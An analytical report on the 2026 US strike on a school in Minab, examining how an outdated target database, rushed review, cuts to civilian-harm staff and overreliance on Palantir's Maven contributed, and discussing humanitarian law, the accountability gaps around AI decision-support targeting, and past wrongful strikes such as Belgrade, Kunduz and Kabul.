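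### Three dozen people

About three dozen people were involved before the first Tomahawk launched, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a summary of the Bloomberg investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process large amounts of information quickly while people make the final decisions about what to attack and when (The New Indian Express). Nothing in the public record of the Minab strike, which people approved at several stages, contradicts him.

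The table lists those who could have stopped the strike in the final days before it, and the information they reportedly had. The last column is an inference from what was available at the time.

| Who | What they had | What would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Target developers and imagery specialists | The old classification and old images | A recent image, or the 2019 note |
| Lawyers | A target described as a Guard facility | Evidence of what the building was now used for |
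| Specialists estimating civilian harm | The same description | A check on who was inside the target |
| The commander | A file that staff had reviewed | Asking how old the evidence was |
| The civilian-harm team | Nothing, as nobody consulted it | A map of schools and homes in the area |

The launch crews were also part of the chain, but they probably could not judge the target. Planners choose a Tomahawk's target location in advance, and the crew may launch it from hundreds of kilometres away.

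The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, according to NDTV. Those images would date from about 2019, but a commercial image from 2018 already showed the playground. The officials' images may have been older than reported, or too coarse. The markings may also have been visible, but people expecting a naval facility didn't recognise them. In that case, newer images might not have been enough unless someone used them to check whether the building was still military.

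Lawyers confirmed that the target was permissible, which was correct for the building described in the file. Specialists also estimated the civilian harm. If they took the building for a Guard facility, they would have looked for civilians around it and probably assumed that anyone inside was military. A mistake about the target's identity can therefore make the estimate of civilian harm wrong even if the specialists' calculations are correct.

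Before approving the strike, the commander had to say whether the intelligence and the precautions for civilians were sufficient. Bloomberg's sources said the commander answered yes to both, and that confidence in the classification was high throughout the chain.

The reviews were not independent, because the 36 people shared a file, and some of them had jobs that did not include checking the target's identity. Possibly none of them looked at a recent picture of the site. If each had independently had just a 5% chance of noticing that the building was a school, the chain would have caught the mistake about five times out of six.

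Two procedures could have provided one. The first was target vetting, which is optional. It is unclear whether Central Command requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official quoted by The Decoder could not imagine a commander skipping it for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for not verifying its intelligence.

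The second was a late re-check. Newser, summarising a report by the news site Semafor, says that under American procedures staff should have removed the site from the target list if anyone had flagged it as a school, and should have rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The public doesn't know whether anyone did that check, or whether it would have involved a new image or only another look at the database.

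This evidence does not show how often the review chain catches mistaken targets, because officials have not said how many other proposed targets the same people removed that week.

### Would the old data have misled anyone?

One explanation is that the data was wrong and any process using it would have failed. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which was probably a common human one. Semafor gave a similar account, adding that the military had treated the school as a static site, a type of target for which current AI tools are used less.

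This view has a lot of merit, because nobody would have had a reason to propose the building without the old entry. Staff using only paper files would have copied the same classification onto the same target list. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that careful people can make this kind of mistake without AI.

Reviewers could have found out that the building was a school without secret intelligence. Its playground was visible in commercial satellite images, and the school had published dozens of photographs of its pupils. A process that required one person to open a recent image of every building on the list would have had a good chance of catching the error, and would have taken a few minutes per target. The outdated entry explains why the school was proposed, but not why nobody compared the entry with the building.

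The data may have included a warning. Harici, a Turkish news site, reports that both MIDB and its intended replacement indicated that information needed updating before use. The report is second-hand and doesn't say whether the warning was attached to the Minab entry or was a general notice. The approval would be much harder to defend if the warning was specific to Minab, since a general notice on thousands of entries would be easy to ignore.

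CNN's sources support the same conclusion. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, analysts could not update all the information before the attack began. If so, some people knew that entries were out of date but ran out of time to correct them, which makes the rush a more important cause.

### The hurry and the missing staff

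The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Before that, staff had to reassess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, work that had previously taken place over weeks or months (Berliner Zeitung). The timetable shrank because diplomatic talks collapsed shortly before the attack and the administration wanted an overwhelming first strike.

Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that hurrying through planned targets is different from reacting to an attack, when there is no time to plan. An officer may have only minutes to decide whether to strike a missile crew that is about to drive away, but the Minab building had been in the same place for years and would still have been there a week later. Delay would have had a drawback, since the plan depended on surprise, but the school could have been left for the second day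 without giving Iran any extra warning.

The Pentagon had also cut most of the staff who worked to prevent civilian deaths. The Biden administration had built up these teams after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that their approach included mapping where civilians were in real time, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said that the teams lost about 90% of their staff, leaving fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one.

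Nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Restoring the nine lost jobs alone would therefore not have helped. The team's review had become routine in recent years but was never compulsory.

Checking 1,000 targets at half an hour each would take 500 hours. Ten people working eight hours a day would finish in a little over six days, and one person would need about 63. The old team of ten could therefore have checked most or all of the list if commanders had brought them in a week ahead, but the single remaining specialist could not have. The team could also have started with the buildings nearest to homes and streets.

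Bloomberg says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school, but it seems more likely than not that it would have. The other reviewers started with a military target and asked whether they could attack it, whereas a civilian-harm specialist would have mapped the neighbourhood and asked who lived, worked and studied there. The school could be found online, though a specialist who drew the map from the same databases might have missed it as well. Current and former officials told ProPublica, which published Allam's article, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the past year. They were talking about American operations in general, and nobody has tested their claim.

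The no-strike list had a similar problem. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating the list. He also said it was well known while he was there that the list was out of date, so the cuts can't explain how it became outdated.

The hurry also doesn't explain how the wrong classification survived from about 2016 until 2026, since nobody was rushing for almost all of that time. More days in February would have helped only if someone had used them to get a new image, search for the address or ask other agencies what they knew, because rereading the file would probably have led to the same approval.

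### Leaving the checks to Maven

Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven. They expected the system to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target. When it raised no alert about Minab, they could have taken that as a sign that the file was sound.

That would be an error of omission, like those the British mammogram readers made when the AI left a cancer unmarked. A busy person could make it just by assuming that the software is meant to check how old the data is, without believing that Maven is cleverer than a human analyst.

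Bloomberg's sources did not explain why people expected this of Maven. It is also not public how many did, whether any of them worked on the Minab file, or what they would have checked themselves if they had known Maven would not. Without those facts, this explanation is plausible but the least well supported.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of Maven's data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. It also said that nothing showed its software had failed. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of Maven's data, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

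Palantir and the officials could both be right, because the software may have done everything Palantir promised while its users relied on it for something nobody had promised. Palantir has employees inside Central Command's headquarters in Florida, some of them former senior officers, who keep the system running. No one has reported whether these employees knew what the staff expected of the software. If they did, they could easily have corrected the staff.

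The officials who spoke in March said that technology had probably not caused the error, while those who spoke in September described people who trusted technology to find it. These accounts do not necessarily contradict each other either, because software that played no part in creating a mistake can still make people less likely to notice it.

The strike might still have happened without Maven, because the wrong entry and the interest in the Guard's navy would have been the same. But there might have been fewer targets. Staff who needed hours for work that Maven did in minutes might have prepared a shorter list for the first day, without the school on it, or had more time to check each building. The administration chose the pace, and Maven made it easier to reach. Without Maven, commanders might still have demanded 1,000 targets, and exhausted people might have checked them even less.

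The evidence best fits an old mistake that went uncaught because the process didn't require anyone to look at the building. The hurry and the missing staff plausibly explain why nobody did. Reliance on Maven may also have contributed, and the Pentagon's unpublished report could show how much.

### Software that re-checks targets

After the strike, Palantir built new functions into Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions look for anything that would disqualify the target, and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

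An anomaly might be a school or a misspelt street name. There are no public figures for how many anomalies the software has found, how many it has missed or how often it raises false alarms. The source is also unnamed and may have an interest in making the product look good.

These functions could have caught the error at Minab only with access to the tool that held the 2019 note, to recent images or to the open internet. Comparing entries within the main database would have revealed nothing inconsistent, because the site had been listed there as a Guard facility for years. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. These services would provide independent information, because the people who put a school on a public map do not get their facts from an American military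 database.

Software is better suited to this task than to deciding who is a militant. It can quickly compare 1,000 addresses with a map, and a person can settle each alert by looking at a picture. Suppose the program raised 60 alerts for 1,000 targets, and 50 of them were false. At half an hour per target, checking the whole list would take 500 hours. Checking only the 60 alerts would take 30 hours, which even a small team could manage before a first strike.

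But the new functions also give staff good reason to expect Maven to warn them about bad intelligence, which some of them wrongly expected before. They may then stop checking targets that have no alert. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 targets are protected sites and that reviewers working unaided would find six. If the program finds eight and the reviewers stop looking for the rest, two get through instead of four. If it finds only four, six get through, two more than if the army had not used the program.

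The software would be most likely to miss schools without a website or an entry on a public map. These are probably more common in poor and rural areas, and a new school may open months before anyone adds it online or to a map. Central Command could estimate how many the software misses by running an exercise in which it reviews old target files for places where the army already knows that a school or clinic has replaced a military building. The Minab file as it stood on 27 February would be an obvious choice.

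## What law and policy ask of the person who approves

The people who reviewed the Minab target had a legal duty to check it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it isn't. These duties are the same whether a person or a program proposed the target.

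The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but they are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as obligatory. A 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists target verification among these rules. According to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*, both treaty and customary law regulate attacks in wars between states and in wars with armed groups.

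When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it defined "feasible" as what is practicable at the time, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Other countries have used similar wording. A planner who has a week to study a fixed building must therefore do more than an officer whose target is about to drive away.

The Protocol also requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. Britain applies the rule about people only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The Pentagon long denied that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 it revised its *Law of War Manual* to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates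 otherwise.

This presumption helps only if the reviewer has doubts. The Minab file described a Revolutionary Guard facility, and confidence in it was reportedly high. The duty to verify is more useful here because it applies even when the reviewer feels sure.

Courts judge these decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander, using what that commander knew or could have found out at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly judged the destruction necessary from what he knew, even though it may have been unnecessary in hindsight. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required more than honesty in its 2003 judgment against General Stanislav Galić. It judged whether an attack was excessive by what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available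 information, would have expected.

### Twenty seconds and a score

Suppose an officer, like the one in Abraham's report, has 20 seconds to review a man's name and score and cannot open the intelligence behind them. A court would have to decide whether the duty to verify applied to this officer. It probably would if the officer authorises the bombing, because that means deciding upon the attack. It is less clear whether the duty applies to an analyst who only passes the name on.

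*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of systems like Lavender into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. In Gaza, qualification would mean deciding which kinds of people the army may lawfully attack, such as fighters but generally not civil servants. Classification would mean deciding whether a particular man is one of them, and identification would mean checking that he is the person in the house at the time of the strike. Confirming that the target is male helps very little with any of these steps. Engineers also influenced the classification before the officer saw the name, reportedly by including some civil defence workers in the training data.

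An officer can use a score to judge how much doubt there is, if the army has tested how often men with that score turn out to be civilians. Suppose a list of 100 men includes ten civilians, four among the 80 men with very high scores and six among the 20 just above the threshold. An officer who knows only the overall error rate would give every man a one-in-ten chance of being a civilian, but for those near the threshold the chance is three in ten. The Protocol doesn't set a percentage at which doubt begins, but a reasonable commander who knew these figures would check the 20 men for longer or leave them alone.

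A court could ask whether the officer could have requested the phone records, taken more time or rejected the name, and whether anything on the screen gave the officer reason to do so. It could hardly blame the officer for missing something in records the officer could not open, but it could ask why the officer approved the strike without them. If nobody can check the name and real doubt remains, the presumption of civilian status requires the officer to refuse approval.

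The approving officer's best defence would be that someone else was responsible for checking the intelligence. Armies could not function if everyone had to repeat everyone else's work, and the Israeli source who described five stages of approval said that a separate officer verified the intelligence. The approving officer could reasonably rely on that check unless they knew, or had good reason to suspect, that nobody was really doing it.

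The officer's understanding of the tool would matter too. An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, suggests that commanders should know which data feed a system, how it weights them and where they are vulnerable. It recommends simulations to teach commanders to recognise anomalies, and says the Israeli army already has procedures that encourage critical use of such systems. An officer who did not know that a change of phone could raise a man's score would not meet this standard, though whoever designed the training might be at fault.

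### The commander who set the pace

A more senior commander probably chose the 20 seconds, the threshold and the officer's access to data. Feasible precautions for that commander include giving reviewers the raw data, assigning more reviewers or attacking fewer targets each day. The commander would need a military reason for the hurry, such as a missile crew preparing to fire. A junior militant at home for the night usually doesn't provide one.

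Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, worry that fast targeting will change what counts as reasonable. If most armies check names in seconds, a court may come to think a reasonable commander does the same. They mention a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, six people could give each target 20 seconds, while half-hour checks would require 500 people. Human Rights Watch likewise warns that the standard of civilian protection could gradually fall as states accept less human judgment.

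Technology can also raise the standard. The ICRC reports the argument that decision-support systems could help armies comply with the law by analysing more information more quickly. If a program can compare 1,000 addresses with a public map in a few minutes, a commander can no longer claim that this is impractical. An army that buys software to find targets faster should therefore have to verify more, at least where that software also makes verification easier.

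The judgment would also depend on what the commander knew about the data. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. He said that analysts repeatedly warned their superiors, who accepted the situation, about overdue records. If his account is true, a court could ask whether the people who relied on the database should have known that some buildings it listed as military had become civilian.

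### Does Directive 3000.09 cover decision support?

*DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the US Department of Defense's main policy on the subject, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 text applies this to the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and also requires rigorous testing. People who authorise or operate the weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to the department's summary. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 American white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every case. The directive therefore doesn't set a minimum time for a check or specify what a reviewer must see.

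The directive also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A program that recommends targets but cannot fire seems to fall under this exclusion. However, the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find possible targets and show them to an operator. If the Army built Maven's functions into a missile battery, the directive would cover them. A lawyer could also argue that separate software is part of whatever weapon it directs.

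CSIS proposes a broader definition that includes the software commanding a weapon. That definition would still cover only systems that select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would exclude software whose recommendations need a person's approval.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that, but no revised version appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by the recommendations of decision-support systems, and which civilian-harm staff were responsible for such systems.

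Congress may put the directive's central phrase into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" and enable commanders to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The relevant sections cover military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so they might apply more broadly than the directive. The bill does not explain what human judgment would involve (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The House and Senate are still negotiating the final version (Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*).

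Decision-support software gets less scrutiny than autonomous weapons, partly because it doesn't fire weapons itself. The legal scholar Taylor Woodcock makes this point in an article summarised in the Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments*. For this reason, Dorsey and Bo urge regulators to look beyond autonomous weapons.

A broader Pentagon policy, set out in a 2021 memo, does apply to such software. It lists six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for identifying targets and improving tactical decisions. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some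 projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps. But the principles are not binding, and the office that teaches them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

America's allies use similarly open wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The officer with 20 seconds to review a target and a colleague with two days could both claim to meet these standards.

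### What states have agreed about automation bias

In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by the end of 2024. It covers military AI in general, including decision support, and says states should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand their limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Training alone may not prevent automation bias, since warnings did not protect the clinicians in the chest X-ray study from it.

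A UN expert group has spent years negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons. The May 2025 draft describes these weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This excludes decision-support systems that require a person to approve each strike, even if that person approves everything. The text also includes measures against automation bias among operators. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to start negotiations based on the group's draft.

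The group's parent body met in November 2026 and agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Some countries had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. The chair wanted a two-year mandate for a binding protocol, while the United States proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding one. States discussed decision support in separate UN exchanges on military AI in June 2026.

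### Why a criminal case is hard

Failing to verify a target can violate the law of war without being a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) does not list failure to verify as a separate offence. The closest offence it lists is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, but a reviewer who mistakes a civilian for a militant intends to attack a militant. Under the statute, a factual mistake, even a careless one, is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge.

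Launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is a separate crime. This charge might better fit some strikes on homes, including those on real militants. A prosecutor would have to prove what the attacker expected, so an honest estimate of civilian deaths that was too low would help the defence.

Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk. It might describe an officer who knew Lavender's error rate and still approved names in seconds. Courts differ on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful. The ICC's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and in the 2009 case against the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, the court's judges held that recklessness did not meet that requirement.

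Approving many targets creates another difficulty. Suppose an officer approves 50 names from a list on which 10% are civilians, and cannot tell which. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 are militants is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The officer has almost certainly approved a strike on at least one civilian, but can truthfully say that each man was probably a militant.

The ICC's statute treats people as intending a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that this covers predictable errors on a target list. The defence could reply that the officer who approved the list accepted the risk of hitting civilians but never made them the object of attack. The defence has the stronger argument under the statute's current wording, although no court appears to have settled the question for AI-generated lists.

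The commander who set the pace is also difficult to convict. Under command responsibility, military superiors are liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is easier to prove than knowledge, but a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If the reviewer made an honest mistake, the commander is not liable under this doctrine because there was no crime.

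Prosecutors can instead accuse a commander of ordering a crime, or of committing it through someone who is not guilty, but they then have to prove the commander's own intent. National military law may offer an easier charge. American service members can be guilty of dereliction of duty through negligence. That charge fits a careless review much better than a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, and it carries much lighter penalties.

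### States and contractors

A state can be responsible for an unlawful strike even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Under the Protocol, it is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation. Suppose one analyst knew a record was old, another had a recent photograph of the building, and a commander who knew neither fact approved the strike. A criminal court might acquit all three, but another court could still find that the state had not done everything feasible to verify the target, because its own staff had the necessary information.

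The state may also avoid legal responsibility for an honest mistake. Woodcock and Dorsey accept that accidental harm to civilians does not violate the law of war, but argue that relying on information known to be outdated is closer to recklessness than to accident.

Claims are difficult to enforce. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and national courts generally grant foreign states immunity for what their armed forces do in war. Victims therefore depend heavily on the attacking state to investigate itself. *JUSTICE* acknowledges that such investigations may be harder when an AI system cannot explain its output comprehensibly.

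Companies that supply targeting software usually do not decide on attacks, so the duty to verify does not fall directly on them. The ICC can try individuals but not companies. To convict an engineer of aiding a crime, an ICC prosecutor would have to show that the engineer acted for the purpose of facilitating it. Employees of a company that sells software for lawful targeting are very unlikely to meet that test, even if the software has serious faults.

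Civil claims have failed for other reasons. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner in 1988 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims, partly because it held that nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to people against whom force is directed in combat. The court applied this rule even though the Vincennes had fired at civilians by mistake.

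The government could still hold a supplier to its contract, though Palantir's contracts reportedly make the government mainly responsible for the quality of Maven's data. Congress can ask companies what their software did, but according to Banner and Backbone, a new executive order directs federal contractors to notify the White House of such requests. This could make contractors less willing to answer.

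### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it and know how it will behave. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may no longer be able to predict what it will do. It would then be unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine would make little sense.

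Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered blaming the programmer, the commander or the machine. The programmer may have warned of the risk and cannot control what the machine later learns. The commander cannot predict its choice of target, and punishing a machine would be meaningless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical, because fighting a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths.

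In decision support, a person approves each strike, but this closes the responsibility gap only if that person meets Matthias's conditions of knowledge and control. A reviewer who cannot check the recommendation lacks knowledge, and one who cannot safely refuse it has little control. Investigators can identify such a reviewer from the signed approval, but the reviewer may not deserve the blame.

The person who approves a target recommendation may be blamed when the system fails. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure in a complex automated system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. This protects the system's reputation and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where attention focused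 on operators who had limited control over what went wrong.

Matthias worried that nobody would deserve blame, and Elish worried that the wrong person would receive it. Both could happen after the same strike. A court might acquit an analyst for lack of intent, and the army might still end the analyst's career without changing the threshold or the time limit.

Other philosophers argue that someone is responsible. Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) contends that commanders can have enough control over the harm an autonomous weapon does to be morally responsible for it, even if they do not control each action. The argument is stronger for decision support, because a commander can set the threshold, demand independent information or stop using the system. A commander who knows that a list has a 10% error rate also knows that it will contain wrong names, even without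 knowing which ones.

This reply is convincing as a moral argument about a commander who knew or could have found out the error rate. It does not remove the legal gap, because blameworthy carelessness is often not a war crime. It is also less convincing when many people each contributed a little, for example by leaving a record out of date or assuming that another office had checked it. A state could reduce this problem by naming one officer who must approve the threshold, the known error rate and the minimum check before anyone uses the system. That officer could not later claim that someone else had set the rules, though they would not be guilty of every mistake.

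Being able to shift blame might also affect the review itself. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss "moral buffering", in which people rely on a machine because this spares them guilt if something goes wrong. They ran the Australian tests mentioned earlier, which found no detectable effect of AI inputs on decisions. In those tests, 81 officer cadets watched video clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached friendly troops, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct AI-style labels on the objects, some had wrong ones and some had none.

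The result does not support the idea that people become careless when they can blame a machine, but it is a weak test of that idea. The cadets could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, and nobody would investigate them for a wrong answer. A reviewer who can see only a score needs the machine more and has more reason to want to shift the blame.

### When every strike is lawful

Even a reviewer who applied the law perfectly might do little to limit the destruction in a war. The law of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Reviewers make this comparison separately for each attack, and a strike that passes does not become unlawful because thousands of others have passed.

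This is why Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany worry about software that lets armies find and strike far more lawful targets. They say it erodes a principle of restraint in the law of war. They are most concerned about wars between deeply hostile sides, where moral and practical reasons for holding back are already weak.

One proposal is to adopt stricter proportionality rules for strikes that use decision support. One version would presume a strike illegal if civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold. Another would permit harm to civilians only in strikes on high-value targets.

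The table shows how these limits might work, using the earlier comparison between a human process that finds 100 targets a year and software that finds 18,250. In this example, all the targets are lawful and 2% are high-value. Half the strikes are expected to kill one civilian and half to kill three.

| Rule | Strikes a year | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Human process, ordinary review | 100 | 200 |
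| Software, ordinary review | 18,250 | 36,500 |
| Software, at most two expected deaths per strike | 9,125 | 9,125 |
| Software, high-value targets only | 365 | 730 |

The threshold prevents three-quarters of the deaths in this example, but the death toll is still about 46 times that of the human process. The threshold limits the harm from each strike but not the number of strikes. The high-value rule reduces that number directly, so it comes closer to what Shereshevsky and Shany want.

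That rule depends on who decides what "high value" means, a difficulty Shereshevsky acknowledges. A commander who wanted more strikes could label more targets "high value." Commanders could also treat a threshold as permission, as critics say happened in Gaza with the figure of 20 civilian deaths.

Shereshevsky also warns that the limits must not reward an enemy for hiding among civilians. If an army is forbidden to strike when more than two civilians are likely to die, its opponent can protect a missile crew by placing it in an apartment block. Present law already creates some of this incentive, but a fixed, public number would strengthen it.

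Rules that cover only strikes using decision support could lead an army to choose a less accurate way of identifying targets. Even if its software were more accurate than its analysts, the army could face stricter limits under the proposal when it used the software, so it might rely on the analysts instead. It would also be hard to define which strikes the rules cover when software plays some part in nearly all of them. Applying the limits to every strike would solve both problems, but armed forces would resist this even more.

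A state acting in self-defence may use only necessary and proportionate force. Many lawyers apply this limit to a war as a whole, so a defender of the current law might argue that it already limits the total. But lawyers disagree about how far the limit continues to apply once a war is under way. Because it concerns governments, it also gives an analyst no reason to reject the next lawful target.

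Without the software, armies might still hit as many targets as their analysts could find, or use more artillery against whole areas. If so, restricting decision support would save fewer people than the table suggests.

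## Who has been held responsible after wrong strikes

Courts rarely decide who is responsible for a wrong strike, because armed forces usually investigate and punish their own people. In three well-known American cases, people approved the wrong target without AI. In one case someone lost their job, and in another nobody was punished.

### Belgrade, Kunduz and Kabul

In April 2000, eleven months after the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six managers. The dismissed officer had picked out the building on a map, using a method unsuited to aiming bombs. Reviewers at the European Command and the Joint Staff had also missed the error, but these sanctions applied only to CIA staff. CIA Director George Tenet and Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre had explained the mistake to Congress in public, but the CIA did not publish its inspector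 general's report. The United States paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the injured and the families of the three people killed.

In October 2015 an American gunship fired on a hospital run by the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. Afghan troops had wanted an attack on a different building, which the Taliban had occupied. The aircraft had taken off early, without the no-strike list, and the crew matched a spoken description to the wrong building. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The hospital was on the headquarters' no-strike list, but nobody there realised that the coordinates matched.

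Central Command published a redacted version of its Kunduz investigation in April 2016 and took administrative action against 16 people, including a general. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand and retraining, but nobody faced a criminal trial. The investigation found that some of the 16 had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. The command said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières wanted an independent inquiry but never got one.

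In Kabul in August 2021, American analysts followed a white car for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker named Zemari Ahmadi, for a bomber. The drone strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the strike, but he thought viewers could easily have missed the child. He blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law. The defense secretary accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody. Said summarised his findings at a press conference, but his full report stayed classified. The New York Times later obtained redacted documents from a separate military inquiry into the strike, but only after suing.

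| Strike | Killed | Sanctions | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | 3 | One CIA officer dismissed, six managers reprimanded | Testimony to Congress |
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | Administrative action against 16 people | Redacted investigation |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | None | Spoken summary, then some redacted documents |

The only dismissal followed the strike with the fewest deaths, so the death toll does not explain who lost a job. A better explanation is that investigators of the Belgrade and Kunduz strikes could identify a particular person's error, such as misusing a map technique or breaking a rule, while Said described a series of judgments that seemed reasonable but led to the Kabul strike. Three cases can't prove this, and China's anger may have mattered as much as the evidence in the Belgrade case.

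If the explanation is right, the less an army requires of its reviewers, the harder it is to find that any of them broke a rule. For example, an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has done nothing punishable if the rules allow a review that short.

### Discipline in Israel

Israel's army has punished officers quickly in at least one case. In April 2024 its drones attacked three vehicles belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen and killed seven aid workers. Six of them were foreigners, and their governments demanded an explanation. Four days after the attack, the army dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders, including the head of its Southern Command. It said its forces had mistaken the aid workers for Hamas gunmen and that the strikes seriously violated its procedures.

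Drone operators had been watching that convoy, and the army's published summary did not attribute the mistake to Lavender or the Gospel. A strike that killed a man at home with his family after Lavender wrongly marked him is much harder to investigate. Abraham's articles on the two systems describe how officers approved targets but do not report what happened to anyone who approved a wrong one.

An inquiry would first have to learn that the man was a civilian. If the army recorded everyone it killed from Lavender's list as a terrorist, as +972 reported, its files would not list his death as a mistake. The inquiry would then have to decide whether an analyst who skipped the independent check broke an order, as the army's account implies, or had permission from superiors, as Abraham's sources said. If the analyst had permission, most of the blame would fall on those superiors. A written copy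 of the permission, or a log showing that hundreds of officers also skipped the check, would help establish whether the analyst had it.

### The Minab report

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school in Minab, according to the Hindustan Times summary of Bloomberg's investigation. Nearly nine months later, the Pentagon had not published an explanation.

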